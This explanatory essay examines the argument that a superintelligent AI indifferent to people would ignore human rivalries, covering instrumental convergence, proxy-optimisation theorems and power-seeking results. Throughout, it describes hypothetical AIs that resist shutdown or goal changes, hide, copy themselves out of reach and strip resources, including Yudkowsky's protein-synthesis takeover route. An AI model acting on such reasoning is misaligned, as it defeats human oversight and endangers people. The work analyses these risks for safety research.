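# Would a capable AI care about human rivalries? Indifference, instrumental convergence and their limits

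## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a sufficiently capable AI whose goals did not include people would treat contests between nations, companies and individuals as minor disturbances. The argument comes from work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the main ideas between 2008 and 2012, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought them to a wide readership in 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

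The claim bears on the race between the United States and China to build capable AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes the case of an American superintelligence that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system could disempower both countries, leaving China no better off than under American dominance.

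### The claim in four steps

In its strongest form the claim runs as follows.

1. An AI can be highly capable and still have final goals that give people no weight, for or against.
2. Most such goals go better with more resources (energy, matter, computing hardware) and with more power, in the sense of an ability to achieve a wide range of goals.
3. A capable enough AI can get those resources and that power without human cooperation, and can keep people from taking them back.
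4. So which country, company or person is ahead of the others makes no difference to what the AI does.

The claim is conditional, so someone can accept all four steps and still doubt that anybody will build an AI with such goals. It also doesn't require the AI to hate people or love power for its own sake.

### The terms

The ideas are fairly simple, but the vocabulary has put off some sceptics. Yudkowsky set out his version of the argument as numbered statements and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which one he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first statement too full of jargon to judge.

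An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve another goal. For a man with toothache, stopping the pain is the final goal. Ringing the dentist and catching the bus are instrumental goals, and he would drop both if the pain went away.

An optimiser is a system that searches its options for the one that scores best on some measure. A car's route planner, for example, compares routes and returns the quickest. It does this even if the quickest route runs past a row of bedrooms, unless somebody has included traffic noise in the measure.

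Where outcomes are uncertain, the usual measure is expected utility. A utility function *u* gives each possible outcome *o* a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

Suppose a walker puts the chance of rain at 30%. Staying dry with her hands free is worth 10 to her, carrying an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, and getting soaked is worth 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 8 and leaving it at home has 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she takes it. Rain would also ruin her neighbour's barbecue, but her utility function has no term for that, so it doesn't affect her choice.

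In a 2008 talk, whose transcript he posted a year later, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the standard economic argument for expecting an AI to behave like this. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever becoming better off by its own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids losses of this kind only if it acts as though it were maximising some utility function under some set of probabilities. Omohundro argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would look for such weaknesses and remove them, unless the repair took too many resources.

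That last condition matters more than it seems to. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) points out that an agent with no prospect of meeting a clever exploiter loses little by keeping a few incoherent beliefs, and saves itself the effort of fixing them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts adds that exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real system only approximates it, and some may not come very close. She imagines a house-tidying robot made of a vast number of fixed reflexes, which would tidy reliably but never look for strange new ways to make the house tidier. If buyers mostly want machines like that, the step from having a goal to wanting ever more resources is much weaker for the systems that companies sell.

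The orthogonality thesis holds that a high level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. An accountant can use the same skills to keep the books of a hospice or a smuggling ring. Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which leaves open whether a fully rational being would recognise some goals as worthless. He also allowed for exceptions, since a very simple system cannot hold very complex goals, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, asks the reader to suppose that an alien offers a million dollars for every paperclip. People could readily work out how to make a great many paperclips, and a mind that valued paperclips for themselves could do the same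 reasoning.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which AI designs are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states that the possible designs include nice AIs as well as paperclip makers, and that the thesis implies nothing about which of them a researcher would want to build. Anyone who expects a real AI to leave people out of its goals therefore also needs a premise about how developers make AIs.

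Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. Bostrom argues that certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His claim describes a tendency and allows for exceptions among both agents and situations.

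### How the argument took shape

The best-known sentence in this literature comes from Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In the printed book, the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but people are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Most people quote the version from a draft that circulated online, in which the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you".

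Much of the support for the claim's third step comes from the surrounding pages. Yudkowsky complained that people picture a hostile AI as a human genius, or several AIs as a rival tribe at war with the human one, because an opponent of roughly human ability makes a good story. He thought the gap could be far wider, comparing it to Goliath against a fruit fly. He imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order, gets somebody to mix the vials by trickery or payment, and within about a week has molecular machinery that can build more of itself. An AI with such tools would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. He presented this only as one route he could imagine. The example illustrates what acting without human cooperation might mean, but it is poor evidence that an AI could do so, and even here the AI first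 needs laboratories and a person to mix the vials.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) has a section on this theme titled "Indifference, Not Malice".

The reasoning about resources comes from Omohundro (2008). *The Basic AI Drives* argued that an AI with harmless goals will not necessarily be harmless. It listed several "drives", defined in the abstract as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Goal-seeking systems would try to understand and improve themselves, since they would benefit from a better algorithm for the rest of their existence. They would make their goals explicit as utility functions and approximate rational economic behaviour. They would protect those functions from alteration and their internal measure of success from corruption. They would also protect themselves from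 damage, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro's running example was a robot that wants only to win games of chess. A later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), sorts the drives into four families (self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement) and works through what the robot would do. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. If the roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to kill him, because nothing in a utility function about chess counts against murder. It would also want money for chess books and tutors. Where others hold the resources, Omohundro expected such systems to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The drive to acquire resources does not by itself determine whether an AI would trade or use one of the other methods.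 That depends on how well each method works and what the AI would give up by using it.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He noted that few people would say a typical adult has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one serves almost everybody's goals by avoiding trouble. He listed five convergent instrumental goals and attached conditions to each.

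| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with most final goals | A condition Bostrom attached |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working for its goal | Software that can copy itself may care little about any one copy |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged) | A future self with the same goals will go on serving them | An agent may change its goals so that partners will trust it |
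| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Knowledge may cost more than it returns, or good advice may be at hand |
| Technological perfection | Better methods get more out of the same inputs | The benefits have to exceed the cost of developing and learning the technology |
| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy can serve almost any purpose | It may not pay for an agent with poor technology, or with rivals of similar power |

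Self-preservation is the least intuitive of these for a machine that nobody built to fear death. An article in Scientific American explains it with the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so the instruction alone gives it an incentive to disable its off switch.

The argument can apply to modest goals too. In Bostrom's example, an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then go on using resources to check that it has counted correctly and that every paperclip meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the AI has no reason to stop unless another action has a higher expected utility. The example assumes that checking has no downside for the AI and that the AI maximises without limit. Later researchers have turned this kind of reasoning into theorems about idealised agents.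 Bostrom also warned that other powerful agents complicate the argument in ways that nobody fully understood.

Yudkowsky and Soares combine these ideas in *Instrumental Convergence*, writing that "The issue is not malice, but indifference." They argue that current methods of making AIs can produce an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers can neither predict nor shape well. A superintelligence would probably end up caring about a great many strange things, and happy, free, living people would not be the best means to any of them. It would have much the same priorities almost regardless of what those things were. It would want to survive and to share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible. It would therefore want to stop people from building another one, and it would not control how soon they might do so. It would prefer fast plans, because less can go wrong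 in a week than in a century, and plans that leave few decisions to anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to hide, place copies of itself out of reach, build supply chains that need no people (at first through hired workers who know nothing of one another), and remove the human ability to interfere.

Critics have disputed the premise about goals. Grace notes that image generators trained on photographs very seldom draw a face without a nose, and suspects that an AI trained on examples of what people value might come similarly close to those values. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), accepts a significant chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction but does not think it nearly certain, partly because he thinks designers could aim for a system that is humble, cautious and multilateral. Both objections concern how often the claim's condition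 would hold and leave the conditional claim itself unchallenged.

### Indifference and irrelevance

The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe does not care about people, but it would spend a great deal of effort on them. It would watch for suspicion among its developers, hide from governments, and plan around nuclear weapons and competing AI projects. This is consistent, but it shows that the claim conflates not caring about people with not paying attention to them.

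Indifference means giving a thing no weight, for or against, in one's final goals. A fact is irrelevant to an agent, by contrast, if neither knowing it nor changing it would help the agent reach its goals. A builder with a plot beside a river can be indifferent to the river's course even though it is highly relevant to her plans. She has to know where the river bends, because the current will undercut a house on the outside of the bend. If she has no other plot, she may even pay to move the channel.

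If a contest between countries is irrelevant to an AI's goals, the AI must also be indifferent to who wins, because if it cared which country won, changing the result would help it reach its goals. But an AI can be indifferent to who wins even when the result affects how well it can reach its goals. The fourth step of the claim, that human rivalry makes no difference to what the AI does, requires irrelevance, so indifference alone is not enough to support it.

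Much of the famous material supports only the weaker idea. The remark about atoms and the orthogonality thesis are about what an AI might value. Whether a human contest matters to its plans depends on its situation, such as who controls its electricity, who can switch it off, and who is about to build a competitor. Bostrom observed in a footnote that human beings might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. He noted in another that, in standard formal models, information has no value to an agent if it will never affect a decision, which is a starting point for a formal test of irrelevance. If one company plans to shut an AI down and its competitor would keep it running, the AI has a reason to find out which of them will own the data centre next year, even if it cares about neither.

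Indifference and irrelevance need separate arguments, because indifference depends on what training does to an AI's goals and irrelevance depends on its circumstances, which can change while its goals stay the same. An AI that relies on human engineers for power and spare parts has reason to follow their quarrels. It may lose that reason once it becomes an independent AI, one that could maintain its hardware, energy and supplies without human help.

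## How an objective that leaves people out uses up what they need

A gardener who wants only the heaviest possible pumpkin will pull up the lettuces growing beside it because they take water and light the pumpkin could use, though she has nothing against lettuces. An AI whose objective gave people no weight could harm them in the same way if it used up limited resources they needed.

Designers might accidentally leave people, or part of what people care about, out of an AI's objective. An AI usually works towards a proxy objective, a measurable target that captures only part of what its designers want. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagined a powerful AI with all human values except one that somebody forgot. A later forum post, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, mentions two of his examples: without boredom the future might be endlessly repetitive, and without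 consciousness it might be meaningless. Several researchers have since tried to work out when an omission does this much damage.

### A partial objective and a shared limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world by *L* numbers, one for each attribute that people value. Human utility *U* and a cost function *C* both rise with every attribute. A state *s* is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, so people can't increase every attribute without limit. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

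The designers can't write *U* down in full, so they give a robot (the paper's word for any AI agent) a proxy utility function that covers only *J* of the *L* attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step, staying within the feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement into the proxy. As the system optimises those two, total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with any other pair of attributes.

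Their Theorem 1 shows that if the robot's changes settle on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. To prove this, suppose that an omitted attribute *k* is still above its floor in the final state. The robot could lower *k* slightly without losing proxy score, since the proxy doesn't depend on *k*. This would free resources, because *C* rises with every attribute, and the robot could use them to raise an attribute *j* that the proxy does cover. The new state would be feasible and would score higher, so the old one can't have been the best the robot could reach.

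This happens without any hostility, and the robot need not even know what *k* is. But the proof assumes that resources can be moved from *k* to *j* at some rate, however poor, and that the proxy keeps rising with *j*, however much of *j* the robot already has.

This example uses invented numbers and the resource limit from the paper's example. The four attributes are scientific discovery, energy supply, the welfare of nation A and the welfare of nation B. None can fall below zero, and their squares can sum to at most 100. Human utility is the sum of the four attributes. If all four start at 5, their squares sum to 100 and utility is 20, the highest possible.

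Suppose designers give an AI only the first two. The AI does best by putting everything into science and energy in equal parts, which raises each to √50, or about 7.07, and reduces the welfare of both nations to 0. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while human utility falls from 20 to 14.1. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

| Start (science, energy, A, B) | Utility at the start | End (science, energy, A, B) | Utility at the end |
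|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| 5, 5, 7, 1 (A ahead) | 18 | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| 5, 5, 1, 7 (B ahead) | 18 | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 (resources to spare) | 12 | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 |

Both nations end at a welfare of 0, whichever was ahead, but the lead could affect which one loses welfare first. Lowering a nation's welfare from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the shared limit (49 − 36), while lowering it from 1 to 0 frees only 1, so the fastest way for an AI to free resources would be to start with the leader.

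This example supports the idea that an incomplete objective could ruin both sides of a contest without favouring either. It's much weaker evidence that a real contest would be irrelevant to an AI's plans, because the nations in the example are only numbers. They can't switch the AI off, bargain with it or sabotage each other's data centres, as real countries might.

### How much harm follows

An attribute can reach its floor while overall utility rises, as in the last row of the table, where utility goes from 12 to 14.1. If the AI used up the spare resources first, it could raise science and energy to 6.4 each while both nations stayed at 3, for a utility of 18.8. It would start taking from the nations only after that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that stronger optimisation of a proxy doesn't always reduce what people want, since the effect depends on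 the measure, the available choices and the environment.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives conditions under which utility falls below any level one cares to name. It has two requirements:

- For every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level.
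- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor, so that it can go on falling long after the exchange has stopped being worthwhile for people.

If both hold, the robot eventually pushes utility below the chosen level, whichever attributes the designers picked and whatever method the robot uses. Given some technical conditions, diminishing returns are enough for compactness, meaning that each extra unit of an attribute brings people less and less utility relative to the resources it takes. Conversely, if compactness fails, a robot could maximise at least one incomplete proxy while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

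The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that these conditions are too weak in one respect and too strong in another. They are too weak because compactness alone doesn't make anybody worse off. His example has two attributes, happiness and beauty, and a proxy that covers only happiness. If both start at 3, maximising happiness lowers total utility from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, it raises total utility from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty can't go below zero.

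They are too strong because compactness rules out every utility function with a lowest possible value. The theorem therefore does not apply if there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy could still do harm in such a world.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Combined with Theorem 1, this condition implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are today. The illustration meets the condition if everything starts at 5, because the best possible total with nation A at 0 is 17.3, which is less than the starting total of 20. If everything starts at 3, the condition fails because the starting total is 12, which is below 17.3.

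Actual Balance seems the better test for the welfare of nations. Few people would accept the ruin of their own country in exchange for any amount of science and energy, even if a plain sum favored the trade. But Neth's result, like Theorem 1, is about the long run. It doesn't show how soon the harm would come, and an AI that people stopped or replaced early might never cause it.

### A region the agent does not care about

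In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the world into places instead of attributes. They wanted to test the suggestion, which they attribute to Tipler, that powerful agents would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant.

Their universe consists of *n* regions, each in some state. At every step the agent allocates resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources can include technology as well as matter and energy. The agent has a utility function for each region and judges a plan by the sum of these utilities in the universe's final state. The agent is indifferent to region *i* if *U*ᵢ has the same value in every state the region could be in.

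The proofs rely on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a plan within one region that gives back everything put into it and at some point yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since it uses energy at first and returns it later. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved three results about a region that offers a cheap lunch.

If the agent is indifferent to the region and the cheap lunch doesn't get in the way of its best plan elsewhere, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region, though others may not. If the extra resources would also let the agent do better in other regions, then every best plan takes some. The last result covers an agent that cares slightly about what happens in the region. If the resources would raise its utility elsewhere by more than Δ*u*, the most that events in the region could raise or lower its utility, every best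 plan still takes some.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy model, the Bit Universe, to argue for the stronger conclusion that an agent would strip a region bare rather than take only some of its resources. Each region contains *m* symbols, each of which is 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can gain a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X, and can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible outside region *h* and is indifferent to what happens inside *h*. If the other regions together start with at least *m* 0s, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of the symbols in *h*. If two rival nations shared the symbols in *h*, at most one symbol would survive, however they had divided them.

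An agent that does care about *h* also changes it. It turns the symbols into 1s or burns them to make 1s somewhere else, leaving at most one 0, so inhabitants who valued their 0s would be no safer.

The paper allows for several exceptions:

- **Cost.** The agent leaves a region alone if taking its resources costs more than they are worth. Richer supplies elsewhere aren't enough to protect it, because the agent could take both.
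- **Trade.** The agent cooperates with the inhabitants if this yields more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this reasonable only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.
- **Concern.** An agent that cares enough about the region will forgo the gain, though people benefit only if it values states that they value too.
- **Limited optimisation.** The results apply to an agent that finds the best possible plan. No real system can do that, and the model can't show at what point an approximate one would start to behave this way.

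Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that the Earth's resources would not be worth an AI's effort to take. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day (nearly 3 kilowatt-hours) and that living matter holds around 100 million joules per square metre. These figures cover what the AI would gain, but not the resources it would use to overcome people who resist. Whether an AI would give up much by sparing people is a separate question.

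In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), David Thorstad finds the results about indifference unsurprising. He gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would probably agree, since they say their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious.

Thorstad's more serious complaint, which he also makes about later theorems on keeping options open, is that the model contains no assumptions about the people who design the AI. The weight on each region is set outside the model. Designers could give the human region a high weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. They could also forbid certain kinds of act, or limit the utility function so that huge gains elsewhere counted for less. This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as a forecast of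 the AIs that people will build, but it doesn't affect the conditional claim. A high weight also helps people only if it applies to something they want. In the Bit Universe, a region with a very high weight ends up full of 1s, whether or not anyone living there wants them.

### Objectives that leave nothing out

Theorem 1 applies only to what Neth calls subset proxies, which ignore some attributes. He points out that a proxy can be simpler than human values and still respond to all of them. If people value *αx* + *βy* but nobody knows the weights *α* and *β*, designers might use *x* + *y* instead. An AI with an objective like this wouldn't be indifferent to any human concern.

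In the four-attribute illustration, even a modest weight on the nations' welfare helps. If the proxy counts each nation's welfare at half the value of science or energy, maximising it leaves each nation at 3.2 and utility at 19.0. At a tenth of the value, each nation gets 0.7 and utility is 15.5. This protection depends on the form of the resource limit, which squares each attribute, so the first few units of anything use little of the resource. If the limit instead let the four attributes add up to 20, a proxy that valued the nations' welfare at 99% of the rate for science and energy would leave both nations with nothing. The total would still be 20, so only people who cared how it was distributed would count this as a loss.

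In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up Neth's point and studied "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute people value but may trade one for another at the wrong rate. They call a proxy catastrophic if human value falls to its lowest possible level as the AI's optimising power grows without limit, and partially catastrophic if human value ends up at or below some chosen level.

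Their main result about these proxies concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible states are bounded, some tradeoff proxy can lower human value to a given level exactly when some point on the frontier is that bad for people. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objective that rises with both would still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely. In the four-attribute illustration, the worst point on the frontier has 10 units of one attribute and none of the others. A proxy that covers all four attributes could therefore leave people with a utility of 10, worse than the 14.1 they get from the proxy that ignores both nations.

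Including every attribute does help, because the AI then always ends on the frontier and never wastes resources that could have raised one attribute without lowering another. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if the set of feasible states has an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues describe as possible but not very natural.

The same paper has a separate model in which the world has finitely many states and a test checks in how many of them the AI's values match human ones. In its example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People rate the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight on, at 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and at 0 if both turn, because they collide. An AI could share the first three ratings but rate the collision at 1. It would then crash the trains, because it rates that outcome highest, even though it would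 pass any test that tolerated disagreement on a quarter of the states.

Where people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that tolerates a single wrong rating. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so a proxy could match human ratings on 1,023 of them and still be catastrophic. Cross and colleagues prove that when the states form a continuum, no tolerance above zero rules out every catastrophic proxy. They add a spike to the human value function at the worst state, thin enough that the resulting proxy still passes the test.

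The railway AI's objective gives a high value to the collision itself, so it doesn't leave the passengers out. The example is about a mistake in an objective and adds little to the argument from indifference, though it does show how much an unlimited optimiser can magnify the effects of a small error.

All these results concern whether bad proxies exist. They don't estimate how likely training is to produce one, and Cross and colleagues say that their spiked function is "not particularly natural". If the test is strict, they expect most natural proxies to be well aligned with people. Grace's observation that image generators very rarely leave the nose off a face suggests the same. The results also assume unlimited optimising power.

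Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to the question of likelihood by asking how much information a safe objective must contain. They consider fixed objectives that score only outcomes and not the actions leading to them. A catastrophe, in their terms, is a result well below what people would get from a system that did nothing useful. For an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy, they prove that avoiding catastrophe on average requires

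bits of information about human values ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most easily attained outcome if it tried. *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of maximising an arbitrary objective. If most outcomes are bad, *D* is large. If any given outcome is unlikely to be attainable, *p* is small, and the designers must specify a very long list of acceptable alternatives.

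The theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Under this assumption, someone who learned that flooding one city was bad would learn nothing about flooding the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but the groups are still independent of one another. AI systems generalise from examples much more freely than that, so the bound may greatly overstate what designers have to supply.

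### Why limits and corrections change the result

The swap in the proof of Theorem 1 works only if the robot always gains from a little more of *j*, so it fails for a goal that can be fully satisfied. If the AI in the illustration gains from more science and energy only until each reaches 6, meeting its goal takes 72 of the 100 units and leaves 28. That is enough for both nations to stay at 3.7, or for nation A to stay at 5 while nation B drops to 1.7, or the reverse. The AI would be indifferent between these outcomes, and the contest between the nations might well decide which came about.

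A goal with an upper limit may be impossible to satisfy, because a utility function can keep rising towards a ceiling without ever reaching it. Theorem 1 still applies to a proxy of that kind. In Bostrom's example, an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips keeps using resources to check its count. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention Herbert Simon's idea of an agent that accepts any plan scoring above a threshold, but warn that such an agent could pass the threshold by building a second, powerful AI without such limits.

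An impact limit prevents the other half of the swap by stopping the robot from lowering *k*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that keeps every omitted attribute unchanged. If its proxy gives the included attributes the same value that people do, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in human utility. In the illustration, an AI that started with everything at 3 would stop at a utility of 18.8, with both nations still at 3. If everything started at 5, it would change nothing. Such a limit is difficult to build because the robot has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried penalising change to the world as a whole, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to be hard to do reliably.

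Designers can also revise the objective as they go. In the extended version of the model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or turns it off. Regular checks alone don't guarantee a good result, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first one. In the worst case, the person does best by switching it off at once. The result improves if the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. The person can then choose for each new proxy the attributes that matter most at the moment, relative to the resources they use, and each small step makes people better off.

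Combining revision with an impact limit does better still. At each check, the proxy covers the attributes where an extra unit of resources adds the most and the least utility, while the AI holds the rest fixed. Under the paper's assumptions, this leads to the best feasible state. In the illustration with nation A at 7 and nation B at 1, the first such proxy would cover only the two nations. The AI would move resources from A to B until both stood at 5, and utility would rise from 18 to 20. Nation A might object to this. The model has a single human utility function that counts both nations equally, and rivals would be unlikely to agree on one.

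Neth doubts that designers could carry this out. They use proxies because some attributes are hard or impossible to measure, but the method requires them to measure every attribute and its importance. He suggests, more modestly, that they stop whenever things are getting worse, look for a better proxy and start again. People would still have to notice the decline in time and work out whether the AI was causing it.

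Optimising less may also help. Marklund and colleagues study an agent that pays a penalty for straying from a harmless baseline policy. They prove that, under mild conditions, even a proxy containing very little information about human values can improve on the baseline if the penalty is strong enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Their proof shows that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but not how to find them. Cross and colleagues favour quantilizers, which pick from the top fraction of available actions instead of always taking the best one. Either restraint also gives up some of the good an AI could do, so a developer in a race has a reason to loosen it.

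Revising an AI's objective or stopping the AI works only while people can still do it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the robot must not hinder the person who adjusts its proxy objective. Goal-content integrity, the preservation of current goals, is one of Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals and would give an AI a reason to hinder that person.

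## Why many goals favour gaining power, and how far the proofs reach

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that an AI with any of many different goals would tend to resist being changed or switched off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of that reasoning into theorems about what someone who knew nothing about an agent's goals should expect it to do in a given environment.

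### Counting end states

The theorems use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes one choice after another. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and these alone determine the probability of each possible next state. Each state has a reward, a number the agent collects for every step it spends there, and the rewards together represent its goals. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now, and at γ = 0.99 about nine tenths. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the agent as much discounted reward as possible.

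Suppose a robot stands at a junction. One way leads to shutdown, which it can never leave. The other leads through a doorway into a room with three end states, A, B and C, and the robot can pick any of them and stay there for good. If rewards are assigned at random and the robot barely discounts the future, the reward for passing through the doorway hardly matters, and the robot does best by choosing the end state with the highest reward. Shutdown, A, B and C are equally likely to be that state, so it lies in the room three times in four.

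The result is weaker for a robot that gives less weight to future rewards. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the chance that entering the room is optimal is 1/2 + γ/4. That is 50% for a robot that counts only the reward from its next step (γ = 0), 62.5% at γ = 0.5 and almost 75% at γ = 0.99.

Turner and colleagues' proofs work by relabelling the states, so they don't require the rewards to be random. For example, if shutdown is worth 10, A 5, B 3 and C 1, the robot shuts down. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for A, B or C produces three new reward functions, and under each of them the robot enters the room. There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and a state in the room gets it in the other 18.

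The paper defines an agent's power in a state *s* as how well it could do from there on average, across the reward functions it might have:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for already being there, which the agent can't influence, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the doorway has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three such numbers, and shutdown has 0.5, the average of a single one.

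These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the average included only a function that rewarded shutdown and nothing else, shutdown would be the most powerful state. The theorems are therefore about "most" reward functions. For any starting reward function, at least as many of its relabelled versions favour one choice as favour the other.

One of the two main results is about keeping options open. If everything the agent could do after turning left has a counterpart among the things it could do after turning right, then turning right tends to give it more power and tends to be optimal, at any discount rate. The two sides must match closely, and Turner and colleagues admit this condition is hard to satisfy.

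The other main result applies to more environments, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend to finish in larger sets of end states. Since shutdown is a single state with no way out, they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost gets a "game over" screen, while one who turns away can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's real score.

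The counting argument for why a robot would avoid shutdown also applies to staying forever on any particular spot in the middle of a room. The robot may well cross that spot and move on, but it can't move on from shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether. Seeking power can also be a detour. In a small environment from the paper's appendix, the move that leads to more power (0.75 against 0.67) is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

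The definition also assumes that the agent knows how to use its options. A person buying a lottery ticket could choose the winning one, but without knowing which it is, they hardly have the power to win. Turner and colleagues offer another definition based on what the agent knows how to do, under which its power grows as it learns. Counting options therefore measures the power of very capable AIs better than that of weak ones, which may not know how to reach most of the states counted.

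Turner and colleagues proved all this for optimal agents that can observe all of a finite world. They conjecture that agents which care about the distant future would usually gather resources at the expense of other agents. They also say that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Agents that learn

No real AI is optimal in a complicated environment, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the count depends on retargetability rather than optimality. A system is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its reward function, can change which outcome it brings about. Suppose each setting that leads to shutdown can be rearranged into *n* settings that lead elsewhere, with no overlaps (at the junction, *n* is 3). Then at least *n* times as many settings lead elsewhere as lead to shutdown.

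The theorem covers systems that maximise reward, systems that learn by trial and error which action brings the most reward, and even systems that pick an outcome at random. It doesn't cover a system that always chooses to shut down, whatever its settings.

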